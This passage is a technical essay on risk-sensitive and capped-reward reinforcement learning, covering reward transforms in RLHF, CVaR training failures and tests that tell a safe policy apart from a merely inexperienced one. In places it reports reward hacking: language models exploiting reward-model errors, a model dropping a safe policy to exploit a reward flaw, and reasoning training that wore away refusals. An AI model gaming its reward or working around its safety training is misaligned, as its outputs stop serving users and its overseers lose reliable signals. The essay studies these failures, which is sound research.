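A horizon of about 10 steps suits CartPole, where a bad push soon tips the pole. The update then depends mostly on the last few actions before the fall, with less noise from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues also discounted rewards by 0.99, so the equivalence is only approximate in their experiment. Their risk-neutral agent used 0.99 as well, so the experiment can't separate the effect of caution from that of a shorter horizon. A risk-neutral agent with a discount factor of 0.905 would be a natural control.

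This effect depends on a shortcut in the update, which leaves the rewards before an action out of that action's weight. Liu and colleagues and Noorani and colleagues both use it. In ordinary REINFORCE, the shortcut doesn't change the expected gradient, because the earlier rewards contribute nothing to it on average. With the exponential utility, it does, because earlier rewards multiply the weight instead of adding to it. In an undiscounted 50-step episode, the exact gradient would give every action a weight of −0.07, while the shortcut gives the first action −0.07 and the last −9.05. The missing factor is always positive, so it changes how much a state counts but not which action looks better in that state.

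The shorter horizon can't explain all the results of Noorani and colleagues. In Acrobot, each step gives a reward of −1, so the sign of β has the opposite effect. β = 0.1 corresponds to a discount factor of 0.905, and β = −0.1 to a factor of 1.105, which makes later rewards count for more. Both agents still solved the task, but their average returns beat only those of REINFORCE without a baseline.

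The exponential weights also change the step size. For an Acrobot return of −50, the weight is about 22,000 times as large at β = −0.1 as at β = 0.1. With plain gradient steps, no single learning rate could suit both agents, and a comparison at equal learning rates would mostly measure the effect of step size. Tuning the rate separately for each β avoids this problem, as long as the neutral agent gets the same amount of tuning.

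### Why the theory and the experiments can both be right

The exponential factor in the regret bounds comes from waiting for rare events, and the experimental tasks contain hardly any. In a deterministic task, a single episode reveals the exact return of a sequence of actions, so the agent has no 1 in 22,026 disaster to discover. On CartPole, learning was fastest with β = −0.1, which makes |β| times the highest return 8.7. In a task built around a rare disaster, a product of that size could require thousands of episodes just to see the disaster once.

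When returns are normally distributed, a risk-sensitive agent needs only slightly more episodes than a risk-neutral one, as long as |β| times the standard deviation of the returns stays well below 1. A mildly risk-sensitive agent can therefore learn almost as fast as a neutral one in a noisy task, and a small gain from a better step size or horizon could outweigh the effect of the extra noise.

A single convergence time would also hide differences within a training run. Risk-seeking agents can be ahead early in training and behind later, and risk-averse agents that transform TD errors can lower their value estimates faster than they raise them.

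An experiment could connect the two lines of work by adding to CartPole a gust of wind that knocks the pole over with an adjustable probability, and giving the agent a slower way of balancing that the gust can't affect. Each agent would need its own tuned learning rate, and the comparison would include risk-neutral agents with good baselines and shorter horizons. If the regret theory describes practical learning, a strongly cautious agent should lose any speed advantage once the gust is rare enough to be hard to observe but still likely enough to change the agent's best policy.

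## Concave curves that flatten out at high reward

The rewards in the earlier tasks were correct by definition because they checked whether the pole was upright or whether the math answer matched the key. Nobody can score advice that way, so developers collect human choices between pairs of answers, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model on the reward model's scores. These scores contain errors, and a language model that trains on them for long enough learns to exploit the errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In an example from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and the model answered with a meaningless string of technical terms. A curve that flattens out at high reward limits how much a model can gain by pushing an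 already high score higher.

### Two flattening curves

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes none of these predictions, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and a curve applied to scores needs a reference point. Let z be an answer's score minus the score of a reference answer to the same question. Then σ(z) is the predicted probability that people prefer the answer to the reference.

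One curve is the log-sigmoid, log σ(z), with slope 1 − σ(z). Another is the sigmoid itself, with slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Suppose the sampled answers to a question all score close to their average, z̄. With u(z̄) as the baseline, the advantage of an answer under a curve u is

u(z) − u(z̄) ≈ u′(z̄) · (z − z̄),

which is the ordinary advantage multiplied by the slope. The slope therefore affects graded scores much as the success weight affects right-or-wrong rewards. The table shows how much the transformed reward rises when the score rises by one point.

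| Score relative to the reference | Predicted chance of beating the reference | Rise in log-sigmoid | Rise in sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| +4 | 98.2% | 0.011 | 0.011 |

With the log-sigmoid, improving the poor answer counts about 80 times as much as improving the excellent one. The sigmoid is convex below the reference and concave only above it, so improving an answer that scores at the reference counts most.

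Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line with slope 1, like the utility of a risk-neutral agent. Far above it, log σ(z) is close to −exp(−z), the exponential utility with β = −1. At z = 4, log σ(z) is −0.0181 and −exp(−z) is −0.0183.

### Slow late or slow early

If a learner's only parameter is its score z, gradient ascent on u(z) raises z at the rate u′(z). The time to move from one score to another is therefore the integral of 1/u′(z) between those scores.

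| Reward | Time from −4 to 0 | Time from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4 | 4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 5 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 63 | 63 |

The log-sigmoid barely slows learning until the model reaches the reference, then slows it sharply. The sigmoid slows learning both far below and far above the reference, so it works best for a model that starts near the reference.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a risk-averse learner shows the opposite pattern, learning slowly at low success rates and quickly at high ones. The entropic learner with β = −4 did this because the logarithm outside the expectation makes its objective convex in the success probability.

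### The log-sigmoid experiments of 2024

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid from the goal that the trained model should answer as the original model would if restricted to good answers, meaning those that people prefer to the reference. By Bayes' rule, this target is proportional to π₀(y) · σ(z), where π₀ is the original model and σ(z) is the probability that answer y is good. Training on a transformed reward u with a drift penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence has an optimum proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/λ). At λ = 1, the two match if u is log σ(z).

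Because of the penalty, the curve changes the optimal policy as well as how the agent learns. Suppose a reward model predicts that two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At λ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

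The experiments tested the curve on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model from an earlier generation, using human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The reward models had 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each question. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal. Each run lasted 20,000 PPO steps, enough to converge.

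Training on transformed scores gave higher win rates than training on raw scores at every amount of drift from the original model, according to two separate judge models. Models trained on transformed scores also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. They had fewer very low and very high scores. Subtracting the reference without the curve made no difference, and applying the curve without a reference for each question made results worse. These comparisons used converged models, so they don't show how quickly each one learned.

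### The sigmoid during training

Fu and colleagues use the plain sigmoid and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). Their two design principles are that the reward should have an upper limit and that it should rise quickly at first, then level off. The limit also helps the critic, the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy, because very large rewards are hard to predict.

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples and tested ten times along the way. When it was trained on raw scores from the reward model, those scores kept rising while its win rate against the starting model fell. The table gives results after the full pass, with win rates adjusted for answer length.

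| Reward for training | Win rate against the starting model (%) | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled linearly to the range from 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Linear rescaling, which has no curve, did nearly as well as the sigmoid, so much of the benefit may come from shrinking the rewards. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, which makes a given drift penalty at least four times as strong relative to differences in score. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on its own also lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. But in a second pass through the data, the win rate declined with linear rescaling and stayed high with PAR, which suggests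 that the shape of the curve matters in longer training.

The log-sigmoid did much worse in Fu and colleagues' experiments than in Wang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues used a weaker penalty, λ = 0.005, while the weakest that Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness with the log-sigmoid was about 0.02. At λ = 0.02, the optimum multiplies the odds of an answer with z = 8 over one with z = 4 by 2.4. At 0.005 it multiplies them by 35, so it still strongly favors higher scores where the curve is nearly flat. The penalty can't explain why PAR did better, because the factor with the sigmoid at 0.005 is almost the same, 34. The choice of reference may explain it. PAR compares each answer with ordinary answers from the starting model, while the log-sigmoid version used the 85th percentile and so began to flatten at a higher score.

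Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on four models and a different set of preferences. With raw scores, PPO collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and the win rate for Gemma2-9B fell to zero after about 2,600 steps. PAR remained stable on both. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward.

PAR made less difference under GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while PAR ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores finished slightly ahead, 0.84 to 0.81. Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO has no critic to stabilize. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also matter. If all the answers to a question have similar scores, the curve multiplies their differences and their standard deviation by the same slope, which then cancels.

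PAR had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly helped by keeping the model near its best for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The curve flattens rather late. Predicted preferences stopped matching the judge's verdicts above about 0.8, but the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope there.

### Combining several goals

Applying a concave curve to each goal's reward makes improvement count more on goals where the reward is low. Wang and colleagues add the log-sigmoids of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If the two judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in both respects. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 scores higher than one with 0.45 and 0.99, because the first pair multiplies to 0.81 and the second to about 0.45. Adding the raw scores would rate the two answers equally.

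This combination outperformed weighted sums of raw scores, both in PPO training and when Wang and colleagues sampled up to 191 answers from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined score. The second test involves no further training, so the gain comes from a better objective rather than different learning dynamics. With a single goal, a curve would make no difference in that test because it doesn't change the ranking of answers.

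*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. "Maximin" means maximizing the worst-served goal, and a soft version still gives the other goals some weight. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a general form whose parameter moves the objective from the average of the goals to their minimum.

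Smith and colleagues' agents learned separate values for performance and for avoiding side effects, which the paper calls alignment. They passed each value x through a curve and added the results. The most successful curve was

f(x) = log(1 + x) for x above 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

If one goal has an expected return of −2 and the other +3, a small gain on the first counts about 30 times as much as the same gain on the second. The curve is applied to the expected return for each goal, not to individual returns, so it changes how the agent treats imbalance between goals rather than risk.

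Smith and colleagues compared their curves with an earlier method that first brings the alignment value up to a threshold and only then improves performance. Their bounded curve is 1 − exp(−x) for every x. The four test environments were small grids. In two of them the agent delivered bottles that it could drop on the way, and dropped bottles broke in only one of these. In Sokoban the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner, and in Doors it had to close doors behind it. A combined score penalized side effects heavily. The table gives average scores over 5,000 training episodes, including a test with the performance reward multiplied by 100.

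| Environment | Bounded curve | Logarithm above 0 | Threshold | Bounded curve, reward × 100 | Logarithm above 0, reward × 100 | Threshold, reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 | −16.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 18.1 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 1.9 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Sokoban | 10.6 | 11.1 | 10.9 | −1.7 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Doors | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | −27.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

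All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the differences mainly reflect mistakes during learning. With breakable bottles, the agent with the logarithmic curve learned faster than the one with the threshold method, perhaps because the curve responds to every change in the alignment value and not only to changes below a threshold. But when Smith and colleagues multiplied the alignment reward by 100, the threshold method scored higher in Sokoban, by 10.7 to 3.0. They didn't test an agent that simply adds the two values, so we can't tell from these results whether a concave curve speeds up learning compared with no curve.

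### Losing the signal for real improvement

The same table is evidence that flattening out at high reward can hurt learning. The bounded and logarithmic curves are identical below zero, so only their difference above zero can explain why the bounded curve failed when rewards were large. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 1 − exp(−x) rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 37, so the agent can't distinguish between rewards above that level.

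*SHIFT* (2026) describes a similar failure in training video generators. Its sigmoid rewards saturated near 0 or 1, so the advantages shrank almost to nothing and learning effectively stalled. Training on raw scores and clipping the advantages fixed the problem. The sigmoid was not centered on a reference, and Fu and colleagues also found that uncentered curves worked less well than centered ones.

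Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for the objection in *Chasing the Tail*. Two of them, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch, also worked on the log-sigmoid paper. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model may rank answers wrongly. At λ = 0.1, training on accurate scores gives 63% of the probability to the best tenth of answers and less than 1% to the worst half. Errors in ranking the best answers therefore do the most damage, and training with a reward model that ranks only those answers correctly can still come close to the optimum. A flat curve limits the damage from such errors but also discards correct information about the best answers.

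One proposed alternative to flattening is to make the reward better at distinguishing between strong answers. The reward in this method is the weighted share of checklist criteria that an answer meets, so two strong answers can tie. Another language model compares such answers and adds criteria that separate them. On health questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%, and performance began to decline much later in longer training. But the improved checklists agreed with the judge on fewer than half the pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors, so there is still a case for some flattening.

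A concave curve discounts every high score by the same rule. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead reweights individual samples by how robust the sign of their advantage is, and reports that this prevents reward hacking while raising the true reward further.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the opposite of flattening. It raises the probability of exceeding each reward threshold, emphasizing thresholds that the model rarely exceeds. MaxRL is the special case for right-or-wrong rewards. In tests that included mazes and code optimization, the method used rare high-reward samples to avoid settling on inferior solutions. A program's speed can be measured directly, so an unusually high score in code optimization is more likely to be a real success than one from a learned reward model.

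## Cautious agents that learn slowly or look safe only early

An agent's accident rate is the chance that it gets into a dangerous situation multiplied by the chance that it then causes harm. A robot that has just started learning might reach a staircase in 2% of its episodes and fall in 10% of those, for an accident rate of 0.2%. After training, it might use the staircase in 90% of its episodes and fall in 1% of those, for a rate of 0.9%. Its accident rate is more than four times higher because it uses the stairs far more often, even though it is a tenth as likely to fall when it does.

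An agent is safe by policy if it has learned to do its task while avoiding harm. It is safe by inexperience if it causes little harm only because it hasn't yet learned to do much. Risk aversion makes the two easy to confuse, because it can make avoiding a hazard the best policy and can also slow learning.

Suppose 5% of successful episodes involve an accident that doesn't affect the reward. In the earlier calculation of learning times, the agent with β = −4 had a success rate of 1.3% when the neutral agent had reached 16%. Their accident rates would then be 0.07% and 0.8%, and both would rise to about 5% by the end of training. The cautious agent's accident rate would be twelve times lower early on only because it learns more slowly. This is an inference from the calculation, since no published experiment appears to have followed a risk-averse agent from the start of training, when it does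 little harm, until it is skilled enough to do more.

### From few accidents to a safe agent

Someone who sees few accidents so far and concludes that the agent will be safe when trained relies on five premises:

1. The accident count captures the harm.
2. The agent had real opportunities to cause harm.
3. The record is long enough for rare harm to show up.
4. More training won't undo the behavior that prevented accidents.
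5. The agent will face similar situations after training.

Counting violations can mislead when episodes vary in length. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that agents might learn to end episodes early, which makes the total cost of their violations look small. It proposes a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps, calculated for different parts of training.

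Counting safety violations only at the end of training misses those that happened earlier. In one task from *CRAX* (2026), a set of safety benchmarks, all but one of the methods exceeded the safety limit during training, though all of them met it by the end.

### An agent that never reaches the danger

An agent trained on CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, usually runs a batch of episodes and learns only from that fraction. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) shows that this can stop learning altogether, because the agent discards its successful episodes.

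Their main example is a maze with a guard. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The agent therefore loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard per crossing, and the short route has the best mean return. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so a longer route around the zone is best for CVaR at 5%.

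An agent that wanders without reaching the goal or the guard scores −32 every time. This is better than the worst 5% of trips by the short route, which average below −60.

The standard CVaR learner got stuck at this score. In some batches it took the long route in up to half of the episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so it never learned from them. In most updates, all the worst episodes scored exactly −32. The algorithm weights each of these episodes by the difference between its return and the cutoff, so every weight was zero.

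Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it is hard to escape. If 25% of episodes share the same lowest return and the agent learns only from the worst 5% of each batch of 400, its chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Someone who counted only payments to the guard would judge this agent very safe, but it has not learned the safe route, and more training of the same kind would almost certainly not help.

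An exponential objective has no cutoff, so it weakens the signal from successes without removing it. Suppose 90% of episodes return −32 and the other 10% follow the long route for a return of 4. The long route's advantage is +32.4 for a risk-neutral learner, while its risk-sensitive advantage is +9.7 at β = −0.1 and only +1 at β = −1. With plain gradient steps, a risk-sensitive learner would still make progress, but slowly.

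In the paper's remedy, the agent first learns from all its episodes, and the fraction it uses then falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions, such as a high fee, lead to bad returns, and creates them more often. The algorithm reweights the resulting episodes to correct for the extra sampling.

In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when it used both the schedule and the sampler. With the schedule alone, it learned the short route, which is the risk-neutral agent's best policy. With the sampler alone, it still failed to learn from its successful episodes.

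The combined method also did well in two other tasks. In the first, with α = 1%, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the neutral agent's rare collisions. The standard CVaR learner did worse than the neutral agent even on CVaR. In the second task, assigning servers to user requests, the standard CVaR learner kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method normally ran five and added more during sudden peaks.

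The sampler needs some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult elsewhere. The designer also has to choose which conditions the sampler can vary.

### Phasing risk aversion in

A schedule lets the agent learn from its successes but also gives it time to settle on the neutral policy. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Return Capping* that the agent can get stuck there when the best neutral and cautious policies are very different. Their alternative keeps every episode but caps its return at a level C, so the agent maximizes E[min(R, C)]. The cap is a concave transformation of the return, with a slope of 1 below C and 0 above it. They prove that maximizing this objective yields a policy with the best CVaR if C is the α-quantile of the returns under such a policy.

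Each algorithm had six runs on a harder version of the maze. The basic CVaR method never learned to reach the goal. A stronger version built on PPO learned the cautious route in two runs and the risky route in one, and failed to reach the goal in three. All six runs with capped returns learned the cautious route. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the basic method learned to bet nothing, although a cautious player can do better by betting.

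The right cap depends on the best policy, which is unknown at the start. Mead and colleagues therefore estimate the cap during training and set a minimum for it. In the mazes, the final policy depended strongly on this minimum. In a lunar landing task, they had to train a neutral agent first to find a suitable minimum.

Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, found a similar failure in a task where an agent decides when to cash in a financial option. In one setting with 20 assets, the standard CVaR method learned to stop almost immediately in 3 of 10 runs, and a method that mixes a neutral and a cautious policy did so in 5 of 10. Stopping at once paid a guaranteed 10, while the best method reached a CVaR of 42. The agents that stopped at once took no risk, so they would pass any test based on variance or accidents.

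That best method, Jeong and Hong's own, starts with a neutral objective and gradually makes it more cautious. It also learns from the rewards at stopping times that the agent didn't choose. It had the highest average CVaR in all 24 settings, but it is unclear how much the gradual schedule contributed, because when they removed it for comparison, they also changed how the method calculated its cutoff.

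In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, older language models, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone or online comments without toxicity. Their schedule started with full batches and gradually narrowed training to the lowest-scoring continuations.

On the most negative movie prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −0.44 after risk-sensitive training, compared with −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −2.61 for the original model. Its continuations were about as long as those of the ordinary model or longer, so the improvement did not come from writing less. Narrowing the batches after 1 update instead of 30 made little difference to the average reward (1.62 and 1.57), perhaps because the model had already trained on good examples. Each continuation in a batch had its own randomly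 drawn prompt, so the lowest-scoring ones probably came mostly from difficult prompts. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra practice on those prompts.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model for many levels of risk aversion, so the user can choose α when running it. In tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each level.

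Both language-model studies concern single pieces of text. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that use tools over many steps, but its method limits the risk of rare, severe failures while the agent is running, not during training. No published study appears to have trained a tool-using language model on a risk-averse objective and tracked its accidents as it became more capable.

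CVaR training can also make accidents more common. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), agents defending a computer network had catastrophic episodes 9% of the time after CVaR training, compared with 1.5% after ordinary training. The CVaR-trained agents also had a worse CVaR, the measure they were trained to improve.

### A disaster missing from the data

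Even an agent that reaches the danger often may not have seen the worst outcome. Suppose an action returns 10, except that with probability 0.001 it returns −90. Its mean is 9.9, but at β = −0.1 its entropic value is

−10 × log(0.999 × exp(−1) + 0.001 × exp(9)) = −21.4.

A cautious agent that knew these probabilities would prefer a guaranteed return of 5. An agent that has to learn them might see any of the following in its first 1,000 tries.

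| Disasters in 1,000 tries | Share of runs | Estimated mean | Estimated entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 9.9 | −21.4 |
| 2 | 18% | 9.8 | −28.1 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 9.7 or lower | −32.1 or lower |

In the first row, every return is 10, so the estimated entropic value is 10 for every β and the estimated CVaR is 10 at every level. A risk-averse objective therefore does not make an agent cautious about events missing from the data.

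The agent also gets no gradual warning. If the first disaster happens on try 100, the estimate drops from 10 to −44 in one episode. Slow learning can delay the first disaster. An agent that tries the action in only 50 of its first 1,000 episodes has a 95% chance of seeing no disaster, which would leave it with an excellent accident record but very little information about the danger.

The cautious agent would need a much longer record to justify choosing this action. It is better off with the certain return of 5 if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 34,000. To rule out such a chance with 95% confidence, it would need about 100,000 tries without a disaster.

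The designer can supply the missing caution as an assumption, for example by adding 10,000 imaginary tries, including one disaster, to the agent's record. After 1,000 real tries without a disaster, the estimated mean is 9.99, but the estimated entropic value is −1.0. The cautious agent now chooses the certain 5, while a risk-neutral agent would still take the gamble. The optimism bonuses described earlier have the opposite effect.

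*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) estimates rare losses with extreme value theory, which uses the large losses in a sample to estimate the probability of even larger ones. This can help when losses come in many sizes, as they do in financial markets. In the example, every recorded return is 10, so there are no losses to extrapolate from and the method can't help.

Testers of language-model agents face a similar problem. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that ordinary runs seldom reach the states that produce the worst failures. Its method allocates more of the testing budget to the states and actions that most affect the CVaR estimate, but it works only if testers can query those states directly.

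### More training and new tasks

Safe behavior at the start of training can disappear later. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a language model that started with a safe policy in a simple boat-racing game. When the model revised its plan using only the reward, it abandoned that policy and exploited a flaw in the reward. In another game, the reward-only version adopted a rule never to move away from the goal, while a version that also received a one-bit danger signal found a safe detour.

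The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that intensive reinforcement learning for reasoning can erode earlier safety training. It cites DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason its way around refusals.

More reassuringly, tool-using agents in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) kept 84% of their safety gains when they were trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. But the second stage made them only slightly more helpful, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safety gains would survive a large increase in ability.

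Accident rates can also fall with experience. In the tests in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety violations became much less frequent later in training. A good early safety record is therefore not always a sign of inexperience, because in some tasks agents have the most accidents early in training.

Safe behavior may also fail to carry over to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate a teacher that ignores safety, in experiments including a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-management tasks. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behavior was much harder to generalize to new tasks. These agents learned by imitation, so applying the result to risk-averse reinforcement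 learning is an inference.

### The case for early caution

Early caution can save time when accidents take a long time to repair. Suppose a neutral robot needs 1,000 episodes to learn a task and has an accident in 2% of them, while a cautious robot needs 2,000 episodes and has an accident in 0.2%. If each repair takes as long as 100 episodes, the neutral robot needs the equivalent of 3,000 episodes and the cautious one 2,400. In a simulator, where repairs take no time, the neutral robot would finish in half the time the cautious one needs.

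Liu and colleagues, who argue that risk-averse agents can converge faster, cite a study in which a safety filter kept an agent out of unsafe states and improved both its performance and its use of data. Several other methods combine safety during training with good final results:

- *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a policy trained on existing data and is pessimistic during learning. On real hardware, its agent learned a near-optimal policy while meeting the safety constraint throughout.
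- *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to keep every policy safe during training. With 400 episodes per estimate, its agent never violated the constraint, while a standard alternative had significant violations.
- *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery policy that intervenes to prevent falls. On a simulated running robot, it matched PPO's reward with a fraction of the falls.

These results show that an agent can learn well without many accidents. But the methods rely on a constraint, an earlier policy or a recovery policy, each of which gives the agent information about danger that a curved reward doesn't, so the results are weak evidence that risk-averse rewards would have the same effect.

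Avoiding danger can also permanently limit what an agent learns. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), safe exploration greatly reduced mistakes on a version of CartPole where the cart had to reach different goals. But the agent succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 98% for a baseline that ignored safety. Its policy avoided states that ended the episode, so it missed some goals close to them.

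### Tests that separate the explanations

Comparing a cautious agent with a neutral one after the same number of training steps can't show why the cautious agent has fewer accidents. The following tests can help distinguish the two explanations, which predict different results.

| Test | If the agent is safe by policy | If the agent is safe by inexperience |
|---|---|---|
| Plot harm against success rate | Less harm than the neutral agent at the same success rate | About the same harm at the same success rate |
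| Match the step sizes | Its advantage remains | Its advantage shrinks or disappears |
| Remove randomness from the task | It learns the same behavior as the neutral agent | It still lags behind or does very little |
| Vary the starting policy | It learns to avoid the harm from every start | The outcome depends on the start |
| Train past the plateau | Harm stays low as success rises | Harm rises with success, or the agent never improves |

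*SafeExplorer* provides a model for the first test. It counts how many times an agent falls before reaching each of several levels of success, and reports how many runs reached each level. Reporting the failed runs is important because an agent that never succeeds may also never fall.

For the second test, an experimenter can add a risk-neutral agent with a lower learning rate. If this agent has as few accidents early in training as the cautious agent, risk aversion isn't needed to explain the low number. With Adam, equal learning rates don't guarantee equal changes in behavior, so it is better to measure how much each update changes the policy's action probabilities.

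One of Mead and colleagues' mazes would suit the third test. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, and the guard charges a random amount that averages zero. The short route takes 6 steps and the long one 14. If the experimenter sets the charge to zero and removes any other randomness, the short route returns 4 and the long route −4, so the short route is best for every β. A cautious agent that still doesn't take it has a learning problem. Granados and Pacheco's CartPole experiment was in effect this kind of test.

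In the original guarded maze, the agent's behavior depended on its starting policy as well as its objective. Greenberg and colleagues report that starting CVaR training from a neutral policy only encouraged the short route, while the ordinary start left the agent wandering. Neither outcome was the best policy for CVaR.

A flat learning curve can mean that the agent has finished learning, is learning very slowly or has stopped receiving a useful gradient. Recording the size of the gradient helps to distinguish a stuck agent from a slow one, but a small gradient can also mean that the agent has found the best policy. Training again from a different starting point can help to check whether a better policy exists.

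Another comparison could use the models of Liu, Wu and colleagues, in which a single training run produces both cautious and nearly neutral behavior. If the models' rate of harmful answers changed with α, the number of training updates couldn't be the cause.
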